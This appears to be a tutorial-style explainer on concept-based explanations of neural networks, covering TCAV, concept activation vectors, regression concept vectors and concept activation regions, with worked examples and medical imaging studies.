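# Concept-based explanations of neural networks and the transfer of concepts between networks by regression

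## Activations, concepts and regression

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", by computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers that mean nothing to a person. Concept-based explanation methods describe those numbers in terms a person can name, such as "striped" or "positive sentiment". The best known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), finds a direction that represents a concept in one network's intermediate numbers and measures how the output responds to it. In later work, researchers fit a regression between the internal states of two networks to test whether a concept found in one is also present, or usable, in the other.

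### Layers and activations

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative results into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors.

For each input, a layer of m neurons produces m numbers, called its activations. Together they form a vector, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. A set of photographs therefore gives a set of points, one per photograph. Concept methods study how these points are arranged, for example where photographs containing stripes lie relative to the rest.

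Most studies in this field use convolutional networks, transformer language models or vision transformers (ViTs). A convolutional network, such as AlexNet, VGG or ResNet, slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, flattens such a layer into one long vector, so a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 256 channels becomes 50,176 numbers. Transformers handle their input as a sequence of tokens and keep one vector per token. The tokens are words or parts of words in a language model, and square patches of an image in a ViT. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes these vectors as a shared channel called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention module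 moves information between tokens, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms each token's vector separately, and both add their results to the stream.

### Why single coordinates seldom match human categories

If one number in a layer were large for stripes and small for everything else, we could detect stripes from that number alone. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) searched for such units in image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a set of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each channel, they took the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the region labelled with a concept, dividing the shared area by the combined area. They called a channel a "detector" for the concept if this overlap was above 0.04, and many channels qualified.

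Freiesleben (2023) objects in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the bar for matching a unit to a concept is very low. Even in the best examples shown, the unit and the concept overlap by only about 30 per cent. In a ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a network has to encode concepts in combinations of channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts to encode. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, for example, has 256. They fitted a weight for every channel in a layer and found that the weighted combination beat the best single channel on average, by up to four times for some colours. For most categories of concept, accuracy at telling whether an image contains the concept kept improving until about 50 channels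 were used.

A single unit can also respond to several concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

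The coordinates are also partly arbitrary. A network can be written as g(f(x)), where f computes the layer of interest and g does the rest. If a matrix Q rotates the activations, the layer produces r = Qf(x), and the rest of the network can undo the rotation by computing g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). The output is then the same for every input, although every number in the layer may have changed. When Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations in this way, individual units detected 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. The axes that training had produced were therefore much better aligned with human concepts than random axes, even though the network's behaviour did not depend on them.

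The coordinate axes are more special in some parts of a network than in others. Inside an MLP block, the non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, which singles out the individual neurons. The residual stream has no such operation. Recent work on language models suggests that MLP neurons can be meaningful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they are as sparse a basis as the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many parts of which few are active at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, which are learned substitutes for MLP layers, and found that in late layers over half of their activity came from features that closely match a single neuron. But a method that has to work in any layer and for any concept cannot count on finding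 one neuron per concept, so concept methods look for directions.

### Where and what

Saliency maps are the older way to explain an image classifier. A saliency map is a heatmap of how much the network's raw score for a class, the logit, would change if each pixel changed slightly. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, distinguish heatmaps, which show "where" the relevant information lies, from concept explanations, which try to identify "what" it is. For example, a bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean that the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the outline of the body mattered. A saliency map also covers only one picture, so a claim about zebras in general requires looking through many maps.

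Kim and colleagues tested how well people can tell from saliency maps whether a network relies on an image or on a caption written into it. They made captioned training images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They trained four networks and checked which cue each one relied on by testing it on pictures without captions. Fifty people looked at saliency maps from two of these networks and rated how much the image and the caption had mattered. The raters were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. TCAV scores closely tracked the true cue, but the raters never saw them, so the experiment is good evidence against those saliency maps and weaker evidence that people would do better with concepts.

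Another known fault of saliency maps is that some methods produce similar maps for a trained network and one with random weights. Barez and colleagues still find saliency maps useful for debugging and first checks. They place concept methods in a middle position. These methods examine the network's internals, but they usually establish only a correlation unless someone also intervenes on the concept and observes how the output changes.

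### Three meanings of "concept"

Definitions of a concept differ across the literature. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) quotes one on which a concept is a human-interpretable, high-level feature that is important for the model's decision. Barez and colleagues define it more loosely, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. The looser definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a given concept matters to the network, which the first definition assumes.

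In practice each method needs something it can compute with, and there are three main candidates. Take stripes.

One approach defines a concept by a set of example images. For "stripes", someone collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs for contrast, and the concept is whatever sets the first group apart. In one test, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and the person who picks them needs no knowledge of the network. But the pictures may share more than the collector intended. Freiesleben gives the example of a collection in which the basketballs are the only orange objects, so the concept could equally be "orange".

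A concept can also be a direction in activation space, represented by a vector v. If v represents stripes, we can measure how striped a photograph is by multiplying each of its activations by the matching coordinate of v and adding the results. In a layer with only two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8), a photograph of a zebra with activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and one of a brown horse with activations (4, −1) scores 1.6. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts this way, so that the score measures the concept and adding a multiple of v to the activations shifts the output accordingly. Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence supports this for some concepts and that there are clear counterexamples for others.

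A concept can also be a component derived from the activations themselves. The activations of n images form a matrix A with one row per image and d columns, which can be approximated by the product of two smaller matrices, A ≈ UW. Each of the k rows of W is a pattern of activation, and each entry of U is a concept coefficient, the strength of one pattern in one image. An analyst doesn't specify the concepts in advance, but names each pattern after looking at the images with the largest coefficients for it. If the images for pattern 7 show zebras, awnings and sailor shirts, the analyst might name it "stripes".

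These objects are related but need not agree. A classifier turns a set of examples into a direction, and a component has both a direction (its row of W) and a set of examples (its top images). However, a factorisation of zebra photographs might well return one component for "striped flank in dry grass" and none for stripes alone.

### Fitting and scoring

Nearly all the methods in this field work by fitting a linear formula to activations. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 3, it classifies the zebra above as striped and the horse as not striped. The points that score exactly 3 form the boundary, and the weight vector is perpendicular, or "normal", to it.

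Regression predicts a quantity rather than a yes or no. Suppose one neuron has activations 1, 2 and 3 on three photographs, and people rate how striped the photographs are as 2, 3 and 7. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, here rating = 2.5 × activation − 1. This line predicts ratings of 1.5, 4 and 6.5, and its squared errors sum to 1.5.

Plain least squares can overfit when there are thousands of neurons and few images. With 1,000 photographs and 2,048 coordinates, it can almost always match the ratings exactly, even if the ratings are random. One remedy is to penalise large weights. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights and shrinks them all, while lasso penalises their absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of neurons. In the example above, penalising the slope with strength 10 reduces it from 2.5 to 0.42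 under ridge and to 0 under lasso. Kondapaneni and colleagues use lasso to predict one network's concept coefficients from another network's activations.

The other safeguard is to fit on one set of images and score on a held-out set. Kim and colleagues, for instance, measure the accuracy of their concept classifiers on a test set one third the size of the training set.

Three scores recur:

- R-squared is the share of the variation in the target that the prediction accounts for. The three ratings have squared deviations from their mean of 14 in total, so the line above reaches 1 − 1.5/14 = 0.89. On held-out data R-squared can be negative, when the prediction does worse than simply guessing the mean.
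- Correlation (Pearson's, unless a study names another) runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale. If a formula predicted 4, 6 and 14 for the ratings 2, 3 and 7, the correlation would be a perfect 1 and R-squared would be −3.4. A high correlation between predicted and true coefficients therefore shows that they rise and fall together, and leaves open whether their sizes match.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is for yes-or-no concepts. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two striped photographs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two plain ones 0.5 and 0.1, the striped one wins in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75; chance is 0.5.

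### Two networks, two sets of coordinates

Networks differ in how they are trained as well as in their architecture. In supervised training, every example has a label. ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. In self-supervised training, the target comes from the data itself, as when a network restores the colours of a grey photograph or a language model predicts the next token. Adversarial training adds inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes and teaches the network to get them right. For example, faint noise added to a picture of a panda can make a classifier answer "gibbon". The training regime also includes the data and the random seed, which fixes the starting weights.

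How a network is trained affects which concepts it has. Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet networks trained on different tasks, and the one trained to colour grey images had almost no units that detect colours, presumably because its input never contained any. Changing only the random seed made little difference to the number of detectors, but the detectors need not be in the same places. The neurons of a layer can be shuffled, together with the weights that lead in and out of them, without changing the output, so neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another.

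This makes it hard to compare concepts between networks. Suppose the stripe vector in one network is (1, 0), and a zebra photograph has the activations (3, 1) there, for a score of 3. A second network computes the same thing with its axes rotated by a quarter turn, so the same photograph has the activations (−1, 3). The old vector now gives a score of −1. The second network still represents stripes, but the vector for them is (0, 1). Often the old vector cannot be applied at all, because the layers have different widths. Bau and colleagues also trained an AlexNet whose last convolutional layer had 768 channels instead of 256, and a vector of 256 weights cannot score 768 activations.

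One way around this is to go back to the examples. Any image classifier accepts photographs of striped things, so an analyst can run the same set through both networks and fit a new stripe vector in each. This works only if the examples exist, and the two vectors may represent different properties that the pictures share.

The alternative is to run both networks on the same inputs and use regression to fit a map that predicts one network's activations, or its concept coefficients, from the other's activations. Kondapaneni and colleagues trace this idea to earlier work that predicted one network's channels from another's, and to Brain-Score, which uses a network's activations to predict recordings from animal brains. Fitting the map requires shared inputs but no labels for the concept. The two networks must also hold similar information in forms that a linear map can connect, and the evidence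 that they do is mixed. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the claim that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, but much less for the claim that their internal representations converge, because recent studies have found that the similarity measures behind the second claim are fragile.

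## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, examines one network at a time. It requires a trained network, access to its gradients, a set of example inputs that defines the concept, and random inputs for contrast.

A layer's activations can differ clearly between striped and plain photographs even if the later layers don't use that difference to recognise zebras. TCAV therefore has two stages, in which the analyst first fits a vector for the concept and then measures how the output for a class responds when the activations move along that vector.

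### Fitting the vector

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" output. She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, chooses a layer, and records its activations for every photograph. Then she trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, Li suggests a support vector machine or logistic regression. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) also mentions ridge regression and lasso.

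If activations a and b both lie on the classifier's boundary, w · a and w · b both equal the threshold t, so w · (a − b) = 0. The weight vector w is therefore normal to the boundary, and moving along it is the shortest way across. Multiplying both w and t by ten leaves the boundary unchanged, so the length of w is irrelevant. The analyst divides w by its length to get a unit vector, the concept activation vector (CAV), which points towards the striped side. For example, weights of (3, 4) have length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8).

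A CAV belongs to one layer, so each layer studied needs its own. The classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures also matters, because a vector from a classifier that can barely separate the two sets means little. *Concept activation vectors* treats this accuracy as a measure of how far the network has encoded the concept. Kim and colleagues take it only as a lower bound, which seems right, since a layer may hold a concept in a form that no linear classifier can find. They found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. This agrees with earlier evidence that early layers detect simple patterns such as edges and later layers combine them.

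They also checked informally, by looking at a few pictures, whether CAVs matched their names. First they ranked pictures by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of a picture's activations and the CAV, divided by the product of their lengths. The top three pictures of stripes for a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" CAV all showed women in neckties. Such rankings are useful because they can expose what else a CAV's example pictures had in common, which for the CEOs was probably suits and ties. In a second check, the researchers altered the pixels of a random image to push its activations as far as possible along a CAV, which gave suggestive patterns for knitted texture, corgis and huskies.

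### Measuring the response

To measure the response, we split the network at the chosen layer. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for input x, and let h be the function that the remaining layers compute, from those activations to the logit of the class "zebra". The conceptual sensitivity of "zebra" to stripes, for one photograph x, is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV v:

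S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Each entry of the gradient ∇h is the rate at which the logit changes as one neuron's activation increases. A step of size ε along v changes neuron j's activation by εvⱼ, which changes the logit by roughly εvⱼ times the gradient's j-th entry. Adding these logit changes over all neurons and dividing by ε gives the dot product of ∇h and v. Conceptual sensitivity is a single number for the whole photograph, whereas a saliency map has a derivative for each pixel.

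Sensitivity is different from the dot product of the activations and the CAV, which measures how striped a photograph is. The zebra photograph with activations (3, 4) scores 5 for stripes on v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient at that point is (−4, 3), its sensitivity is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. The layer then represents the photograph as very striped, but a slight increase or decrease in stripedness would not affect the "zebra" output.

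The TCAV score summarises a class. It is the share of the inputs with that label whose sensitivity is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

A TCAV score of 0.8 means that a small step along the stripe CAV would raise the "zebra" logit for 80 per cent of the zebra photographs. It doesn't measure how much stripes contribute to the decision.

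### An example in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons, the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and five photographs of zebras.

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | no |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4 | no |
| 5 | (0, 2) | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 | yes |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.6. Li points out that the sign of a sensitivity depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The sensitivity is positive below 90 degrees and negative above.

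The TCAV score counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes. The response for photograph 5 is eight times as strong as for photograph 2, but each counts once. Another class with sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −2 and −2 would also score 0.6, although stripes barely raise the network's output for that class in three photographs and strongly lower it in the other two. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation of a current software implementation, defines an alternative "magnitude" score as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of all their absolute values. This gives 2.4/2.9 = 0.83 for the zebras and 0.03/4.03, or less than 0.01, for the other class. *α-TCAV* (2026) instead replaces the yes-or-no count with smooth scores, so that images with sensitivities just above and just below zero no longer count as opposites.

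The gradients in the table differ because the layers above are non-linear. If only linear operations followed, h would have the same gradient everywhere, all five photographs would have the same sensitivity, and the score could only be 0 or 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, found this in networks that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles and other lesions. Only averaging over positions and a linear output follow the last layers of their ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and every run of TCAV on those layers gave exactly 0 or 1. The magnitude score is also 0 or 1 when all the sensitivities are equal, so an analyst who wants a graded answer has to use an earlier layer or report the sensitivities themselves.

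In the same experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained one classifier on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. They measured a TCAV effect as the score minus the average score of random CAVs. The largest effect in this classifier was 83 per cent of the corresponding median for the real melanoma classifiers, even though its logits hardly varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 2.1 to 3.4 for the real ones. This can happen because the TCAV score counts a tiny positive response as much as a large one.

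One advantage of counting signs is that the score does not depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying a network's logits by ten leaves its classifications unchanged and makes its sensitivities ten times as large, but the share of positive sensitivities stays the same.

### Could a random vector do as well?

A TCAV score from a single fit is hard to interpret. Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even two random sets, and the score can change with the choice of random photographs. In the example, suppose the analyst repeats the fit with different random photographs and gets the CAV (0.28, 0.96), about 21 degrees from the old one. The sensitivity of photograph 4 changes from −0.4 to 0.4, and the score rises from 3/5 to 4/5.

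Kim and colleagues repeat the fit many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random examples. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean of the resulting TCAV scores with 0.5. The reference is 0.5 because reversing a vector turns a score of s into 1 − s (leaving aside sensitivities of exactly zero), so vectors with no preferred direction average 0.5. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, here two, so with the usual threshold of 0.05 the p-value has to be below 0.025. A concept whose scores are reliably below 0.5 also passes the test, which means that moving towards it lowers the class output for most of the images.

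Suppose ten fits give a mean score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then t = (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.1/√10) = 3.2 and p is about 0.01, so the concept passes the test. With 500 fits and the same standard deviation, a mean of only 0.52 gives t = 4.5 and passes easily. The test detects whether scores differ consistently from 0.5 on average, so with enough fits even a negligible difference passes.

A more serious weakness is that every fit uses the same concept pictures. If the striped photographs also happen to be brighter than average, all 500 CAVs will point partly towards brightness, and the scores will agree for that reason. Even a fixed set of random photographs, treated as a concept, has accidental peculiarities that all its CAVs would share. Rahman and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing new concept pictures from a larger pool for each of 20 runs.

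In practice, people use far fewer than 500 fits and a different baseline. Li recommends at least ten random sets and compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are fitted with a random set in place of the concept pictures. This is better than comparing with a fixed 0.5 because it accounts for how widely the scores of random vectors vary in that layer. In the code that Kim and colleagues released, the example call sets the number of fits to 2, which is enough to try out the software but far too few to support a conclusion.

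Li's example uses Inception V3, an image classifier from Google, with 50 pictures per set and ten random sets. For the class "zebra", the concepts "striped" and "zigzagged" pass the test and "dotted" fails. Li concludes that stripes and zigzags both help the network identify zebras. That may be true, but zigzags look a lot like stripes, and a CAV for one may well score high because it points partly in the direction of the other.

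### Relative CAVs

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. For such cases, Kim and colleagues propose a relative CAV, where the analyst replaces the random pictures with pictures of the rival concept. To compare striped, dotted and meshed textures, the analyst can train a classifier to separate striped pictures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones, then do the same for each of the other two textures.

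For example, suppose random photographs have average activations of (0, 0), striped ones (3, 4) and dotted ones (3, 0). The simplest linear classifier assigns each photograph to the nearer average, and its normal is the difference between the two averages. The CAVs for stripes and dots against random photographs are then (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which are 53 degrees apart. Both include the first neuron, which might respond to any strong texture. If stripes are compared with dots instead, the difference is (0, 4) and the CAV for stripes becomes (0, 1). Photograph 1 in the table, whose gradient was (1, 0), had a sensitivity of 0.6 to stripes. Its sensitivity to the relative CAV is 0, because its output responded only to the first neuron, which stripes and dots activate equally on average.

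A relative score depends on which concept is used for comparison. Swapping the two sets of examples reverses the vector, so the two scores add up to 1. In Captum's sample output, for example, they are 0.58 and 0.42. A relative score of 0.9 for stripes over dots could mean that stripes raise the "zebra" output or that dots lower it.

Balancing two concepts is another way to separate them. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* describes a network for images from inside the gut, in which polyps and surgical instruments often appear together.

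In that study, 20 pairs of example sets define each concept, with 45 images in each set. The polyp examples and their counterexamples include the same number of pictures with instruments, so the classifier can't use the presence of an instrument to tell them apart. This balancing works for any overlap the analyst knows about and has pictures for.

### Experiments on two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They fitted CAVs, most of them relative, in all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3. The concepts were colours, textures, objects, genders and races, and the example pictures came from labelled collections or a search engine.

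Many results were expected. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts. Earlier researchers had noticed that images optimised to activate a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the dumbbell, so this result has some independent support.

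Other results pointed to biases in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and ping-pong balls were associated with a particular race. Other researchers had already observed the association with race but had not measured it. The race concept had a stronger influence in layers closer to the output, while stripes influenced the zebra class in earlier layers.

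These findings are plausible, but nobody knew the right answers in advance, and agreement with expectations is weak evidence that a method works. The apron result is also ambiguous. The "apron" output rises along a direction that separates pictures of women from the comparison pictures, and that direction may reflect differences in clothing or setting as well as gender.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also looked at adversarial examples. They altered a noise image and an ordinary picture of something other than a zebra until the network classified them as zebras, with 100 and 99 per cent confidence. The TCAV scores for these images still had a different distribution from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that such a difference could serve as an alert, but say it may not be enough to build a defence on.

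### A test with a known answer

The experiment with captioned zebras, cabs and cucumbers is stronger evidence, because each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed which cue it had learned. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30 per cent chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the right caption.

Kim and colleagues fitted one CAV to the pictures of each class and another to captions on a background of shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions and had high scores for the picture concept. For cucumbers, the networks trained with noisier captions did better without captions and had higher scores for the picture concept. TCAV therefore tracked a change in what the networks had learned, which is stronger evidence for the method than scores that match common sense about zebras. However, the test was easy because a caption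 and a photograph of a cucumber have very little in common. More similar concepts, such as stripes and zigzags, would be harder to distinguish.

The study of saliency maps used two kinds of map and the networks with 0 and 100 per cent noise. Each rater did six tasks on a single network, with four images per task. Overall, raters were correct 52 per cent of the time. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture, but raters who saw maps from the network without noise thought the caption mattered more.

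### Diabetic retinopathy

In the medical application, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. It assigned a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Different signs are prominent at different levels.

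For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For level 1, the mildest form, a type of aneurysm typical of level 2 also had a fairly high score, which may explain why the network often misgraded level 1 as level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1.

This is the most useful kind of result TCAV can produce, because an expert recognised a specific fault and had an idea of how to correct it. But the study involved only one expert and did not include changing the model, so it remains unknown whether reducing the influence of the sign would have reduced the errors.

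### Comparing networks by refitting

The experiments on GoogLeNet and Inception V3 include a simple comparison of the two networks. For golf balls, Kim and colleagues tested lacelike, honeycombed and bumpy textures in both networks, and for suits they tested three kinds of tie. They fitted new CAVs in each network using the same concept pictures.

Refitting avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates, and the scores are on the same scale in both networks. If "striped" scores 0.9 for zebras in both, then in each network, moving the activations slightly towards whatever separates the striped pictures from the random ones raises the "zebra" output for 90% of zebra photographs.

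We cannot conclude that the two networks have the same concept, because the procedure does not compare their CAVs with each other. If the striped pictures also have higher contrast than the random ones, the CAV might represent stripes in one network and mostly contrast in the other, even if both classifiers are accurate and both TCAV scores are high.

Differences in scores are also hard to interpret. The score depends on the layer, and there is no agreed way to match the layers of a 50-layer network to those of a 12-layer one. It also varies between fits. Rahman and colleagues fitted CAVs for seven signs from a dermatologists' checklist in ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B/16 classifiers, and compared the resulting profiles of TCAV effects by rank correlation. The average correlation was only 0.318 between networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, and 0.072, or almost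 no agreement, between different classifiers.

Differences in TCAV profiles between architectures are weak evidence that the architectures detect melanoma differently, because the profiles also differ a lot when only the seed changes. Rahman and colleagues also regressed each classifier's output on concept scores for the same images. The coefficients agreed far better than the TCAV profiles did, with correlations of 0.976 between seeds and 0.647 between different classifiers. The researchers note that stable coefficients can still be wrong.

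They also trained 16 control networks, each to detect one known sign, and checked whether TCAV identified that sign. It did so in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls and in none of the four ViT controls. An analyst comparing a ResNet with a ViT using TCAV could therefore mistake the method's failure on the ViT for a difference in what the networks have learned. Their version of TCAV averages activations over positions and covers only two layers per architecture, so other versions may do better on ViTs.

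### Present use

In medical imaging, TCAV is still mainly a research tool. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 studies of networks that analyse microscope images of tissue. A typical use of TCAV in this field is to test whether a network relies on the presence of immune cells to predict a tumour's grade. The review describes TCAV as an emerging method and concept-based methods in general as underused, because it is expensive to have pathologists label the examples and they often disagree about the labels.

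Innani and colleagues recommend several checks, including testing different sets of concept pictures, several layers, and held-out examples from other hospitals and scanners. They also advise adding concepts that should not matter, to see whether these also score high. The software needs checking too. Rahman and colleagues found that version 0.9.0 of Captum reported an accuracy of 0.5 for CAVs even when the two sets were perfectly separable. The error did not affect the CAVs themselves, but it would mislead anyone who used the reported accuracy to decide whether to keep a CAV.

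*TPCAV* adapts the method to networks trained on genomic data rather than images. It applies principal component analysis to re-express the activations along uncorrelated axes, then trains a support vector machine to separate examples of a concept from control samples.

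## Concepts named in advance: graded, non-linear and built into the model

TCAV treats a concept as either present or absent, but cell nuclei vary in size by degrees. It separates a concept's examples from other inputs with a linear boundary, but striped animals may fall into several separate clusters in activation space. It works on a network trained without labels for the concept, whereas a doctor who wants to correct a model's concepts needs a model whose predictions depend on them. Researchers have developed an alternative for each of these cases, and all of them still start from a concept that a person has named.

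### Graded concepts

Pathologists who grade breast cancer look at the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, and larger nuclei get higher grades. To fit a CAV for "large nuclei", an analyst would have to choose a cut-off and ignore all differences on either side of it. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, kept the measurements and replaced the classifier with a regression. If f(x) stands for a layer's activations and cⱼ for the measurement on image xⱼ, the regression concept vector is the v that minimises

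Σⱼ (cⱼ − v · f(xⱼ))²

The predicted measurement rises fastest in the direction of this vector. Sensitivity is calculated as in TCAV, with v in place of the CAV.

This regression runs from one network's activations to a human measurement. It does not connect two networks.

Graziani and colleagues tried the method on a ResNet-101 that they had trained to recognise tumours in small patches of lymph node slides, with a validation accuracy of about 92 per cent. They used 300 patches of breast tissue from a separate collection with outlined nuclei, and for each patch computed the average area of the nuclei, two measures of shape and three of texture. Area and the texture measures were readable from early layers, but the two shape measures, eccentricity and the Euler coefficient (which depends on holes in the outlines), were not. For the Euler coefficient, R-squared averaged almost zero and varied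 widely between runs, so its vector may have been little better than random.

A TCAV score takes no account of such a poor fit. Graziani and colleagues therefore proposed another score:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

They then divide all the Br scores by the largest absolute value among them. The five zebra sensitivities in the earlier table have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.69, so before this scaling Br would be 0.44 with an R-squared of 0.8 and 0.03 with an R-squared of 0.05. The TCAV score is 0.6 in both cases.

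In the tissue experiment, contrast (how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness) had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Correlation (how well one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's) had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so moving towards higher correlation lowered the tumour output for most patches. The Euler coefficient had a Br near zero. Its p-value was 0.01, right at the significance threshold, when tested with TCAV scores, and 1.0 when tested with Br.

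Br's scaling always gives one concept a score of 1 or −1, even if no concept matters much. Dividing by the standard deviation also raises the scores of concepts with weak but consistent sensitivities. If every patch had a sensitivity of 0.001, the standard deviation would be zero and Br would be undefined. The finding about contrast agrees with the grading guidelines, which treat unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality, but this is the same weak kind of support as finding that stripes matter for zebras.

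Using measurements also makes concepts harder to compare. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICON decomposition* that researchers score graded concepts by R-squared and yes-or-no concepts by accuracy, with no principled way to reconcile the two. Their method expresses the importance of both types as a share of the variance in a layer's activations.

### Regions instead of directions

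Suppose a layer has two neurons, and zebras lie near (1, 1), tigers near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A linear output layer can tell the four animals apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. For any linear score w · a + b, the scores of the two striped clusters sum to 2b, and so do those of the two plain clusters, so the score cannot be positive for both striped clusters and negative for both plain ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) use these four animals in *Concept Activation Regions* to argue that we should not expect concepts to be linearly separable, because training optimizes a network only to separate the classes.

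They represent a concept by a region of activation space. The method needs a kernel, a function κ(a, b) that is large when the activations a and b are close together. The concept density at a point is its average kernel value with the positive examples minus its average with the negative examples. With κ = exp(−distance²) and one example at the centre of each cluster, a photograph at (1, 0.5) has a density of 0.39 − 0.06 = 0.33. The positive sign puts it on the striped side. With many examples this sum is slow to compute, so Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which keeps only some of the examples. The concept activation region is the set of points that this classifier labels as striped, and the new score is

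TCAR score = (number of zebra photographs inside the stripe region) / (number of zebra photographs)

They compared regions with CAVs on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The region classifiers were clearly more accurate on held-out examples, especially in the last layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain this by the number of dimensions. Early layers have so many that a flat boundary can separate almost any few hundred points, while later layers have fewer. They also correlated the scores with the true share of each class that has the concept:

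| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

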